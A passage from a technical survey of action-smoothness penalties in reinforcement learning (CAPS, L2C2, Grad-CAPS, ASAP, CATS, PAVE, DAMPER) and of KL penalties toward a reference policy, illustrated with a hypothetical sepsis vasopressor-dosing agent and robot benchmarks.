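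Suppose a policy raises the vasopressor dose by 0.01 for each point that blood pressure falls and by 0.03 for each extra heartbeat per minute. If the pressure falls by 5 while the heart rate stays the same, the dose should rise by 0.05. If measurement error also raises the heart-rate reading by 2, the dose rises by a further 0.06 for no medical reason. A temporal penalty trained on clean records in which only the pressure moves would reduce the policy's sensitivity to blood pressure and could leave its sensitivity to heart rate unchanged. A spatial penalty would reduce both, including the response to blood pressure that the patient needs.

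Low sensitivity in every direction also limits how much the policy responds to real movement, so a spatial penalty can reduce both parts of the bound without a temporal penalty. However, it may also suppress changes in action that the task requires.

### Fitting the penalty to the situation: L2C2 and Grad-CAPS

CAPS can smooth a policy too much because, like other penalties on changes, it favours a constant action when its weight is high. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) reports this problem on four simulated tasks with noisy sensors, where CAPS used the weights from its published code. On a task with a four-legged robot, CAPS reduced the average change between actions from 0.635 to 0.002, but the return also fell from 2,724 to 911. CAPS also scored below the unpenalised agent on the other three tasks. Kobayashi acknowledges that weights tuned to each task might have avoided these failures.

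L2C2 (Locally Lipschitz Continuous Constraint) defines nearby states by how far the state moved in one step. If blood pressure went from 60 to 64, the penalty compares the action at 60 with actions at random points between 56 and 64. It divides each difference by the distance to that point, so the same difference in action adds a larger penalty when the states are closer. The range widens or narrows with the size of the state's movement, so a designer does not have to choose a noise level for each task.

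L2C2 matched or exceeded the unpenalised agent's average return on all four tasks, but its smoothing was weak. On the four-legged robot, the average change in action fell only from 0.635 to 0.531, and on a one-legged hopping robot it rose from 0.157 to 0.174. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) attribute the weak smoothing to flaws in the implementation, including averaging over all states instead of concentrating on the worst ones.

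*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents Grad-CAPS, which changes what the CAPS temporal term penalises. CAPS penalises the size of each change in action, so a steady rise in dose (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) incurs the same temporal penalty as a zigzag (0, 0.2, 0, 0.2). Grad-CAPS penalises the difference between one change and the next, which is zero throughout the steady rise and 0.4 at each turn of the zigzag.

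An agent could also lower this penalty by making all its changes smaller, which would bring back the over-smoothing. Lee and colleagues therefore scale the penalty by the net movement δ over two steps:

$$\lVert(a_t-a_{t-1})-(a_{t+1}-a_t)\rVert\;\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right),\qquad \delta=a_{t+1}-a_{t-1}$$

A small constant prevents division by zero. The tanh factor is close to 1 when the action ends up near where it started, as in a zigzag, and shrinks when the action ends up far from there.

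The Grad-CAPS penalty is a poor match for the hazards in sepsis dosing. Controller B from the first section climbs to an extreme dose in equal steps, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty for a single jump between two steady levels hardly grows with the size of the jump. It totals 1.52 for a jump of 1 and 1.97 for a jump of 5, and never exceeds 2.

Lee and colleagues tested both penalties, CAPS and Grad-CAPS, with four training algorithms on four simulated tasks. Grad-CAPS had the highest average return in 13 of the 16 combinations. But the penalties did not reliably make actions smoother. The average change in action was larger than without a penalty in six combinations for CAPS and four for Grad-CAPS.

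### Limiting sensitivity directly

Chen and colleagues noticed that when they rewarded a humanoid robot for smooth movement, the trained policy also became less sensitive to its inputs, although nothing in the reward mentioned sensitivity. They decided to penalise sensitivity itself. Their method, Lipschitz-constrained policies, maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi(a\mid s)\rVert^2\big]$$

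The gradient measures how much a small change in the state alters the probability of the chosen action. If the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation w, the expected penalty is the sum of the squared sensitivities of the mean to the state, divided by w². Halving every sensitivity cuts the expected penalty by three quarters.

The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which here means that the action may change by at most a constant K times the change in the state. Chen and colleagues began with this limit but replaced it with a penalty on the average squared gradient, so the trained policy has no guaranteed maximum rate of change. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) points out that these methods usually restrict all directions equally.

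In simulation, Chen and colleagues tried several weights. Jitter here is how abruptly the action's acceleration changes.

| λ | Action jitter | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

The smallest non-zero weight removed 91% of the jitter, but Chen and colleagues warn that policies at this weight can still be too jittery to deploy safely. The largest weight made the robot sluggish. The middle value, 0.002, gave less jitter than smoothness rewards did (5.74), with nearly the same return.

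The penalty must cover all of the policy's inputs. This policy received past observations as well as the current one, and penalising sensitivity to the current observation alone left jitter at 7.16. A dosing agent whose inputs include earlier doses and laboratory results could likewise respond abruptly to any inputs the designer left out of the penalty.

### Predicting the next action: ASAP

CAPS and L2C2 both generate states to compare, and some of these may be impossible. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) avoids this with ASAP, a method that treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same earlier state.

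In ASAP, an extra output of the neural network learns to predict the policy's next action from the current state. For example, it predicts from a patient's condition at noon the action that the policy will choose at four o'clock. The same condition at noon could lead to any of several blood pressures at four, so over many examples the prediction approaches the average action across the possible outcomes. A spatial penalty then pulls the policy's actual action at four towards this prediction. ASAP also adds the Grad-CAPS temporal term to discourage actions that zigzag over time.

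On six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% with the training algorithm PPO and 27.9% with another, SAC. Rival methods did less well on the same tasks. With SAC, L2C2 had a worse (higher) smoothness score than training without a penalty on four of the six.

### CATS and the temporal penalty's spatial effect

Ahn and colleagues, including Kwak and Hwang, instead dropped the spatial penalty in October 2026. Their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), uses the squared temporal penalty and rising weight from the second section. They prove that this penalty also limits some differences between states that do not follow one another.

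Suppose states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal penalty pulls the actions at u and v towards the action at s′, and so towards each other. Let L_T be the average squared difference between actions in consecutive states. Let L_S be the average squared difference between the actions at two states drawn independently from those that precede the same s′. The result is

$$L_S\le 2L_T$$

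To prove it, fix s′ and let m be the average action over the states that precede it. The mean squared distance from their actions to the action μ(s′) has two components:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu(u)-\mu(s')\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu(u)-m\rVert^2+\lVert m-\mu(s')\rVert^2$$

The first component, the variance of the actions, equals half the mean squared difference between two independent draws. Averaging the equation over all s′ therefore shows that L_T equals L_S/2 plus a non-negative quantity.

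If u and v are equally likely and have doses of 0.2 and 0.4, and the dose at s′ is 0.3, then L_T is 0.01. Two independent draws give the same state half the time. The other half, they give different states, whose doses have a squared difference of 0.04, so L_S is 0.02, which equals the limit.

The theorem does not show that the policy is smooth between all nearby states. If every state has only one possible predecessor, L_S is zero for any policy, and the theorem provides no protection against noise. Ahn and colleagues therefore add the hypothesis that nearby states often share possible next states. Their measurements support the claim that CATS produces similar actions in states that share a next state. They gathered millions of transitions, grouped those that ended in nearly the same place, and compared the actions at the starting points. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mean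 squared difference between actions in the smallest groups was 0.384 for ordinary PPO and 0.006 for CATS.

### How CATS performed

Ahn and colleagues compared seven methods on five simulated tasks, with PPO and SAC, using ten training runs per combination. CATS lowered the smoothness score in all ten combinations of task and algorithm, by 63.2% on average. The smallest reduction was 7% on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and the largest was 91% on Ant, a four-legged robot, both with PPO. The average return with CATS was never below that of the unpenalised agent, though the uncertainty ranges often overlapped.

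The rivals' results were uneven. These are two of the harder cases:

| Method | Ant with SAC: return | Ant with SAC: smoothness score | LunarLander with PPO: return | LunarLander with PPO: smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3,656 | 2.286 | 221 | 0.209 |
| CAPS | 3,482 | 2.264 | 206 | 0.214 |
| L2C2 | 2,927 | 2.276 | 208 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,609 | 1.940 | 218 | 0.215 |
| ASAP | 3,588 | 1.383 | 191 | 0.213 |
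| LipsNet++ | 4,283 | 2.264 | 135 | 0.144 |
| CATS | 4,251 | 0.557 | 227 | 0.194 |

On LunarLander, four of the five competing methods left the actions no smoother, and LipsNet++ smoothed them but reduced the return by more than a third. However, the tuning favoured CATS, because Ahn and colleagues searched for good settings for CATS and LipsNet++ but took the settings for the other four from the ASAP paper. Equal tuning may close some of the gap.

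To find out what the rising weight contributes, they trained agents on three of the tasks with the weight fixed at either its final value or half that value, which is the average of the rising weight. The rising weight gave a higher average return than both alternatives in five of six comparisons. On Ant with SAC, the return was 4,251 with the rising weight, 3,129 at half weight and 2,572 at full weight, although the full fixed weight produced much smoother actions, with a score of 0.290 against 0.557. On Ant with PPO, the schedule made almost no difference.

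The team then added noise to the observations on Hopper and on Walker, a two-legged robot. At every noise level, CATS remained smoother than the unpenalised agent and had a higher average return, but the noise still made its actions much less smooth. On Hopper with SAC, its smoothness score (higher is less smooth) rose from 0.259 without noise to 1.429 at the highest level, nearly the 1.507 that the unpenalised agent scored without noise.

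Ahn and colleagues moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to bring its tip close to a target and keep it there for one second, and in the other it had to place a cube.

| | PPO alone | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held within 5 cm of the target | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Held within 10 cm of the target | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Placed the cube | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

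In simulation, PPO alone held the arm within 5 cm of the target in 88.5% of attempts. On the real arm, its oscillations grew and it could not keep the tip near the target. Both penalties clearly helped with holding a position. The evidence comparing CAPS with CATS is much weaker, because the team deployed only one policy per method for each task. The better of the two still missed the 5 cm threshold in 30 of 36 attempts.

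### Is a spatial penalty necessary?

Mysore and colleagues argued from their drone flights that a policy needs both the temporal and the spatial term. In the Grad-CAPS paper, Lee and colleagues dropped the spatial term because they read the CAPS experiments as showing that the temporal term mattered more for smoothness. In the drone flights, however, policies trained with only the spatial term flew more smoothly than those trained with only the temporal term.

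Kwak and Hwang's ASAP experiments support using a spatial term. Adding their spatial term to the CAPS temporal term cut the smoothness score (lower is smoother) from 0.371 to 0.235 on Hopper and from 0.872 to 0.389 on Walker, with slightly higher returns. Adding it to the Grad-CAPS temporal term also improved smoothness on both tasks, but the return on Hopper fell from 2,963 to 2,691.

Adding a second penalty to a fixed first one makes the total penalty stronger, so actions should become somewhat smoother. A fairer test compares the returns under each kind of penalty at the same smoothness. When Ahn and colleagues ran this test on Hopper and Walker, temporal-only and spatial-only versions of CAPS had similar returns under moderate smoothing. Under strong smoothing, the temporal-only version kept substantially more of its return. This supports their view that the loss of performance comes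 from restricting every direction.

However, that test used clean observations, and a spatial penalty is mainly meant to handle noise. On Walker with PPO, CATS was smoother than CAPS at low noise levels, but CAPS was smoother at the three highest. At the highest level, CAPS scored 0.961 and CATS 1.116 (lower is smoother), with almost equal returns. CATS was also more sensitive to noise than several spatial methods on LunarLander with SAC. Ahn and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by adding noise to the next state in the temporal penalty, but the return fell. A temporal penalty alone is therefore a good first choice when sensors are fairly accurate, but a designer who expects heavy noise still has reason to test a spatial one.

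### When an abrupt action is correct

Lee and colleagues trained agents to track a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two levels and so requires abrupt actions. The unpenalised agent and the Grad-CAPS agent both scored −14.3, while the CAPS agent scored −18.6 because it rounded off the jumps. Lowering the CAPS weight improved its tracking but brought back the zigzags. Grad-CAPS probably benefits here from its tanh factor, which stops the penalty from growing with the size of a jump. This makes it a good choice for tasks that call for large jumps, but a weak safeguard where large jumps are dangerous.

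Unlike the CAPS temporal term, penalties on sensitivity permit a large change in action when the state has changed a lot. At a sensitivity of 0.01 per point of blood pressure, a fall of 5 points raises the dose by 0.05 and a fall of 40 points raises it by 0.40. The CAPS temporal term penalises the second response eight times as much as the first, even if the patient is collapsing. Chen and colleagues showed on video that their humanoid robots recovered from pushes during real walks, but they did not report how often this worked and tested only basic walking.

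Hopper must react quickly to stay upright. With PPO, its return fell from 2,902 without a penalty to 2,691 with ASAP and 2,362 with CAPS. Kwak and Hwang suggest that ASAP smoothed actions too much in states that required rapid changes.

Another solution is to relax the penalty when a sudden action is likely to be needed. Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, did this for a small car that steers by camera. With a constant penalty, it failed to brake and turn sharply enough at tight bends. They multiplied the penalty by

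$$\sqrt{\text{speed}\times\text{reward}}$$

with both quantities scaled from 0 to 1. At full speed with a reward of 0.1, the penalty drops to about a third of its normal strength, which leaves the car freer to correct a bad course. Over 100 simulated runs each, the car finished 59% of runs without a penalty, 87% with the constant one and 95% with the adjustable one. On a real track, it finished 7, 9 and 11 of 15 runs.

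A sepsis agent could use the same idea by weakening the penalty as blood pressure falls. The designer would have to decide in advance which states justify a jump, and the penalty would give the sickest patients the least protection against a mistaken one.

### What a low score leaves out

These experiments measure smoothness mostly by averages over whole runs, which a rare jump barely changes. Over a week of four-hourly decisions, a controller that holds the dose steady except for one jump of 0.786 has an average change of 0.019, the same as a controller that moves the dose by a harmless 0.019 every time.

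Trained robots show the same discrepancy. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast a simulated humanoid's arm commands changed on average and how often at least one joint exceeded a limit of 5 radians per second.

| Training method | Average rate of change | Share of steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic penalty in the reward | 4.57 | 6.20% |
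| Stronger smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 0.18% |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 1.76 | 1.24% |
| Constraints with one loose limit for the whole body | 1.63 | 1.43% |

The fall in the average from 4.57 to below 2 came with far fewer breaches. Among the three smoother policies, however, the average does not predict the number of breaches. The policy with the lowest average exceeded the limit about eight times as often as the one trained with stronger smoothness rewards. Even with those rewards, the real robot's torso readings spiked intermittently when it walked on gravel.

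## Putting the penalty in the reward, the actor loss or the critic loss

The same penalty on changes in dose can lead to different treatment plans depending on whether the designer adds it to the reward, the actor loss or the critic loss.

### One patient under two placements

Suppose a patient is on no vasopressor at noon, when the agent decides only whether to give intravenous fluid. At four o'clock the agent sets the vasopressor dose. The patient will need a dose of 0.8 without the fluid or 0.2 with it. Fluid has its own risks, so the expected return is 81 without it and 79 with it if the later dose is right. A wrong dose b reduces the return by 10 times the squared error. The designer adds a squared penalty on the change in vasopressor dose, also with a weight of 10.

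At four o'clock, the agent makes the same compromise under both placements. If the patient had no fluid, the agent minimises 10(b − 0.8)² + 10b² and chooses b = 0.4. It loses 1.6 points for the wrong dose and another 1.6 to the penalty. If the patient had fluid, it chooses b = 0.1 and loses 0.1 points to each.

The Q-values differ at noon. With the penalty in the reward, they include both the effect of the wrong dose and the penalty. With the penalty in the actor loss, the critic estimates the unpenalised return of the smoothed policy, so the Q-values include the effect of the wrong dose but not the penalty.

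| Placement | Q-value, no fluid | Q-value, fluid | Choice at noon | Dose at four | Dose needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.0 | 79.0 | No fluid | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward | 77.8 | 78.8 | Fluid | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Actor loss | 79.4 | 78.9 | No fluid | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The reward version steers the patient into a state that needs no large jump in dose. The actor-loss version lets the patient deteriorate and then gives half the dose needed. It still has the higher task return, 79.4 against 78.9, because it gives up no task reward at noon to avoid a later penalty. If a sudden change in dose harms the patient, the agent should plan around it, so the penalty belongs in the reward. If the designer only wants to remove pointless jitter, changing the treatment plan is an unwanted side effect.

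When the penalty is in the reward, the agent has to infer from many trials which actions led to it, because, as Mysore and colleagues point out, a learning algorithm usually has no access to how the reward is computed. A smoothness term in the actor loss gives the algorithm an exact gradient, since smoothness depends only on the policy's own outputs. The actor-loss term also compares two outputs of the current policy, so it doesn't need the state to include the previous action, as a reward penalty on changes does.

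### Moving the penalty in a humanoid robot

Jiang and colleagues directly tested where to put the smoothness penalty in July 2026. Their system, Athena-WBC, trains an 80-kilogram humanoid robot in simulation to imitate recorded human movements. The baseline had smoothness penalties in the reward. Two variants replaced these with a penalty in the actor loss, one using CAPS and the other Grad-CAPS, and a third variant had no smoothing. The team evaluated all four on ten hours of ordinary movements and three hours of harder ones, none of which the robot had trained on.

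| Smoothing | Success, ordinary | Success, hard | Error, ordinary (mm) | Error, hard (mm) | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 68.3 | 70.4 | 0.54 |
| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 66.2 | 66.7 | 1.46 |
| CAPS in the actor loss | 98.75% | 93.30% | 65.2 | 66.6 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAPS in the actor loss | 98.95% | 93.39% | 66.6 | 69.2 | 0.56 |

The error is the average distance between the robot's body parts and their target positions, and the action rate is the average squared change between consecutive actions.

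The reward penalties made the robot conservative. On fast training movements such as running and jumping, it failed 3.6% of the time with the penalties and 1.3% without any smoothing. But removing the penalties produced jitter. The unsmoothed policy had more high-frequency action than the baseline in 4,309 of 4,319 recorded movements.

Grad-CAPS gives the most useful comparison because its action rate nearly matches the baseline's. It had 42% fewer failures than the baseline on ordinary movements and 19% fewer on hard ones. It also had less high-frequency action than the baseline in 3,441 clips, compared with 584 for CAPS. The differences in tracking error are small relative to the standard deviation across movements, which is 15 to 34 millimetres.

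This experiment changed the effort penalties as well as the placement of smoothing. The baseline's reward penalised effort, including large torques and fast joint movements, but the other three variants dropped those penalties. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the robot use more force. Keeping the effort penalties and moving only the smoothness term would separate the two effects.

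The actor-loss penalties also left a slow sway in some movements, which higher weights did not remove. Such a sway changes little from one step to the next, so it adds little to either penalty. Jiang and colleagues also combined several trained policies into one and trained it further with no smoothness term in the reward. The combined policy lost some of its smoothness during this training, with its action rate rising from 0.66 to 1.03. They have not yet reported systematic tests on the real robot.

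### When a reward penalty makes oscillation worse

Ahn and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that a smoothness penalty in the reward can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse, meaning the agent rarely receives task reward. One study they cite, *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021), used a driving simulator in which agents chose among actions such as changing lane and accelerating. The researchers subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever an action differed from the previous one, then evaluated the trained agents without this penalty.

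They tested the penalty with two standard training methods and with their own, which learns when to repeat the last action. On a two-way road, the penalty with all three methods reduced the share of steps at which the action changed. At an intersection, where the task reward was sparse, it increased that share.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the penalty disrupted the original reward structure and trapped the agents in a poor local solution. Early in training, an agent seldom reaches a sparse reward, so the penalty may be its only feedback for many steps. If crossing the junction earned 1 point and took ten changes of action, the penalties would remove half the reward before the agent had learned that crossing was worthwhile.

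This explains why learning might stall, but not why the action would change more often, since an agent can avoid the penalty by repeating one action. The intersection also differs from the two-way road in traffic and manoeuvres as well as reward. The study used a single penalty size and did not vary reward frequency within one task. It shows that a reward penalty can increase the action changes it is meant to reduce, but sparse reward is only a suspected cause.

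Reward penalties have worked well in other studies. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) combined them with frequent rewards for progress and reports smoothness gains of 34 to 35% in four test scenarios, along with slightly greater distance from obstacles. In *Growing Q-Networks* (2024), a larger reward penalty on the squared size of the action also made control noticeably smoother, with little loss on the original task. Kobayashi and Yamanaka nevertheless leave reward penalties out of their comparisons, saying that the effect of such penalties depends heavily on the other terms in the reward.

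When the reward is sparse, a designer can leave it unchanged and add a smoothness penalty to the actor loss instead. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) did this for a small aircraft, replacing an earlier reward penalty with CAPS. The critic then had a simpler reward to predict, and learning was faster. The bias towards gentle control also helped the agent find the stable flight that earned the reward.

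Putting the penalty in the actor loss can also fail. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), a simulated robot arm kept overshooting its target. Penalties on the size and change of its actions slowed learning and did not fully stop the oscillation, and the arm spent the most time on target without any penalty. The agent's model of the arm's movements also became less accurate, even though the penalties applied only to the policy. A likely reason is that gentler actions gave the model less varied data to learn from.

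### PAVE: smoothing the critic alone

An actor learns by following the slope of the Q-value with respect to the action. If the slope points towards a higher dose in one state and a lower dose in a nearly identical one, the actor learns two very different doses. Lee and colleagues (whose formula for the best action's sensitivity appears in the first section) argue that this uneven Q-function is the root cause of abrupt actions and that smoothing the actor doesn't remove it. In January 2026 they proposed PAVE (Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization), which adds penalties to the critic loss and leaves the actor's training rule unchanged.

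The formula implies a limit on how fast the best action can change with the state:

$$\left\lVert\frac{da^*}{ds}\right\rVert\le\frac{M}{\mu}$$

M is the fastest rate at which the slope changes with the state, and μ is the smallest curvature of Q around its peak. Reducing M alone can backfire. If M falls from 4 to 2 but the Q-function flattens so that μ falls from 2 to 0.5, the limit doubles from 2 to 4. PAVE therefore adds three terms to the ordinary critic loss:

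$$\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_1\lVert\nabla_aQ(s+\varepsilon,a)-\nabla_aQ(s,a)\rVert^2\\
&+\lambda_2\lVert\nabla_aQ(s',a)-\nabla_aQ(s,a)\rVert^2\\
&+\lambda_3\max\big(0,\;v^\top\nabla_a^2Q(s,a)\,v+\delta\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The first term compares the slope in a state with the slope after adding a little noise ε, and the second compares it with the slope in the next state. The third preserves curvature. For a single dose, it adds a penalty unless the second derivative is at or below −δ, which means that Q bends downwards sharply enough. (With several actions, v is a random direction in which to measure the curvature.)

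Lee and colleagues tested PAVE on six simulated tasks. With the training algorithm TD3, it had the best smoothness score on all six, and its return matched or exceeded the unpenalised agent's on five. With SAC, it had the best smoothness score on two. The share of steps at which the slope reversed direction fell from 25.4% to 2.3% on a pendulum and from 9.0% to 1.4% on Walker. On Ant, that share fell only from 35.5% to 33.3%, and the smoothness score improved by only 13%.

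Adding the terms one by one on Walker supports the argument about curvature. The two slope terms together improved the smoothness score from 1.990 to 1.497 but reduced the return from 4,834 to 4,648. Adding the curvature term improved the smoothness score further, to 1.272, and raised the return to 5,563.

These results show that a smoother critic can produce a smoother policy, but not that an uneven critic is always the cause of an uneven policy. A policy can become smooth while its critic stays uneven. On the pendulum, CAPS cut the smoothness score from 1.590 to 0.464, although the share of states where the critic had a properly curved peak fell from 47% to 38%.

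Ko and colleagues later reran PAVE with its published settings. The table compares their TD3 results with the original ones. Lower scores are smoother.

| | Original, no penalty | Original, PAVE | Rerun, no penalty | Rerun, PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, return | 3,056 | 3,305 | 3,604 | 3,328 |
| Hopper, smoothness score | 2.715 | 0.950 | 3.061 | 1.022 |
| Walker, return | 4,834 | 5,563 | 4,596 | 4,996 |
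| Walker, smoothness score | 1.990 | 1.272 | 1.937 | 1.991 |

The smoothing held up on Hopper and, to varying degrees, on the four other tasks, but it disappeared on Walker. Both teams used five training runs per method, so chance differences between runs may explain part of this. Even so, the Walker result is not a safe basis for choosing PAVE.

### DAMPER: when smoothing and return conflict

A penalty in the actor loss can push the policy's parameters in a direction that lowers the return. In September 2026, Ko and colleagues proposed DAMPER, which removes that part of the push before each update. It computes two gradients separately, $g_R$ from the ordinary actor loss and $g_T$ from the squared difference between actions in consecutive states. If they conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it replaces $g_T$ with

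$$\tilde g_T=g_T-\frac{g_R\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_R\rVert^2}\,g_R$$

Suppose the policy has two parameters, with return gradient $g_R$ = (2, 0) and smoothness gradient $g_T$ = (−1, 1). An ordinary penalty with weight 3 gives a combined gradient of (−1, 3). Because the first component is negative, the update would make the policy smoother but lower its estimated return. DAMPER removes the −1 from $g_T$ and keeps (0, 1), which smooths the policy without opposing the return.

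DAMPER also adjusts the length of the smoothing gradient $g_T$, which is often too weak to matter. A setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much to strengthen it. At η = 0, DAMPER leaves a weak gradient at its original length, which here gives a combined gradient of (2, 1). At η = 1, it scales $g_T$ up to the length of $g_R$ before removing the conflict, which gives (2, 1.41). If $g_T$ is longer than $g_R$, DAMPER shortens it to the length of $g_R$ regardless of η.

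DAMPER improved the smoothness score in all 12 combinations of six tasks and two training algorithms, and had the best score of the seven methods in eight. The return did not always survive. These are four of the TD3 results:

| Task | Return, no penalty | Return, DAMPER | Score, no penalty | Score, DAMPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 206 | 266 | 1.815 | 0.313 |
| Ant | 4,749 | 5,281 | 2.044 | 1.261 |
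| Hopper | 3,604 | 3,078 | 3.061 | 0.240 |
| Walker | 4,596 | 4,275 | 1.937 | 0.346 |

The return can fall because DAMPER protects only the critic's current estimate, for one small update at a time. That estimate may be wrong, and the policy's new behaviour leads to new states and new estimates. Removing the conflict still helped on Hopper, where the return fell from 3,078 to 317 when Ko and colleagues always added the rescaled smoothing gradient in full. The smoothness score improved to 0.053, presumably because a robot that barely performs the task does not need to vary its actions much. The same change made almost no difference to the return on LunarLander.

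On five of the six tasks, DAMPER was smoother than an ordinary actor-loss penalty at all 20 fixed weights tested, from 0.05 to 1. On Hopper, the smoothest fixed-weight policy scored 0.714 against DAMPER's 0.240 (lower is smoother), but its return was higher, at 3,338 against 3,078. The fixed-weight policy was also smoother than PAVE, which scored 1.022 when rerun, at nearly the same return. A single well-tuned term in the actor loss can therefore compete with more elaborate methods. The comparison is slightly unfair to PAVE, though, because the fixed weight was the best of 20 and PAVE used its published settings.

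### Choosing a placement

None of these experiments compared returns at equal smoothness with the same penalty in each of the three places, so the choice of placement depends partly on how each one works.

A penalty for real harm, such as the effect of a sudden vasopressor change on a patient, fits naturally in the reward, where the agent can weigh that harm against survival and plan to avoid it. The designer should include the previous dose in the state and check that the penalty does not outweigh a rare task reward. If the agents at the intersection failed because they seldom found the reward while exploring, this should be less of a problem in offline learning, where the recorded outcomes do not depend on the agent's exploration.

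An agent that picks from a short list of doses by Q-value has no actor loss, so the penalty must go in the reward or the critic loss. Putting it in the reward avoids the zero gradient of the critic-loss term as printed in the sepsis study, because a reward penalty enters the training target as an ordinary number. PAVE cannot directly replace that term because it needs the slope of Q over a continuous range of doses.

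For a robot or other fast controller with continuous actions, the actor loss is a sensible first choice, especially if the task sometimes requires quick movements. It also adds little computation. Ahn and colleagues measured 19.8% more training time for CATS, their temporal penalty with a rising weight. DAMPER is worth trying when a fixed penalty either has no visible effect or damages the return. Ko and colleagues found that it made each TD3 update take 1.45 times as long.

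PAVE made each update take 5.3 times as long in the same test, although Lee and colleagues found that training as a whole took at most 1.4 times as long with TD3. Before using PAVE, a designer can measure how often the slope of Q reverses between consecutive states. Frequent reversals suggest that the critic's gradients are pushing the actor in contradictory directions. If reversals are rare and the actions still jump, the cause is probably something else, such as a task reward that favours switching between extremes.

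## Penalising departure from a reference policy

A designer can penalise a policy for departing from a *reference policy*, meaning one that people already trust, such as clinicians' recorded practice, a safe controller or the model before training. Unlike a smoothness penalty, which compares a policy's actions with each other, this penalty grows as they depart from the reference policy's actions. It keeps extreme actions rare if the reference rarely takes them, but it also preserves the reference's mistakes.

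### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual measure of departure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. In a single state it is

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where π₀ is the reference. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when π often takes an action that π₀ seldom takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the reference gives the top dose to 1% of patients and the new policy gives it to 10%, the divergence is 0.14 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.07, so the order matters.

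Most papers write the weight of this penalty as β instead of λ. The policy then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by the total Z, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

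$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. For any two actions a and b, it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Every β points of extra reward multiply an action's odds by about 2.7. If a decision has later consequences, a Q-value that includes future penalties replaces the reward.

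### An extreme dose with an overrated reward

Suppose the reference policy gives an extreme dose with probability 0.001. The dose is no better than the others, but its learned reward is 10 points too high. At β = 2, the odds of giving it rise by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and its probability becomes 0.148/(0.148 + 0.999), or 0.13.

| β | Probability of the extreme dose | KL divergence from the reference | Factor by which a true 1-point advantage raises a dose's odds |
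|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 6.4 nats | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.51 nats | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.008 nats | 1.2 |

At β = 5, the agent still gives the extreme dose seven times as often as the reference does. The last column shows the drawback of that protection. The formula contains only the learned reward, so a higher weight suppresses real improvements in the same way as errors.

A dose that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero however high its reward, because any other probability would make the KL divergence infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compare KL divergence with total variation distance, which lacks this property. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other, so moving 5% to a dose that the reference never gives counts the same as moving 5%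 to a common dose. They prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that gain probability are those with the highest expected reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

The exclusion also applies to a correct dose that the reference policy never gives. It often fails to apply to actions that a designer wants excluded, because neural networks that output probabilities normally give every action a nonzero probability.

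### Entropy regularisation

*Entropy regularisation*, which rewards random choices to encourage exploration, is the special case in which the reference is uniform, meaning that it gives all n actions the same probability:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\log n-H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

H is the entropy. Since log n is fixed, penalising departure from the uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy.

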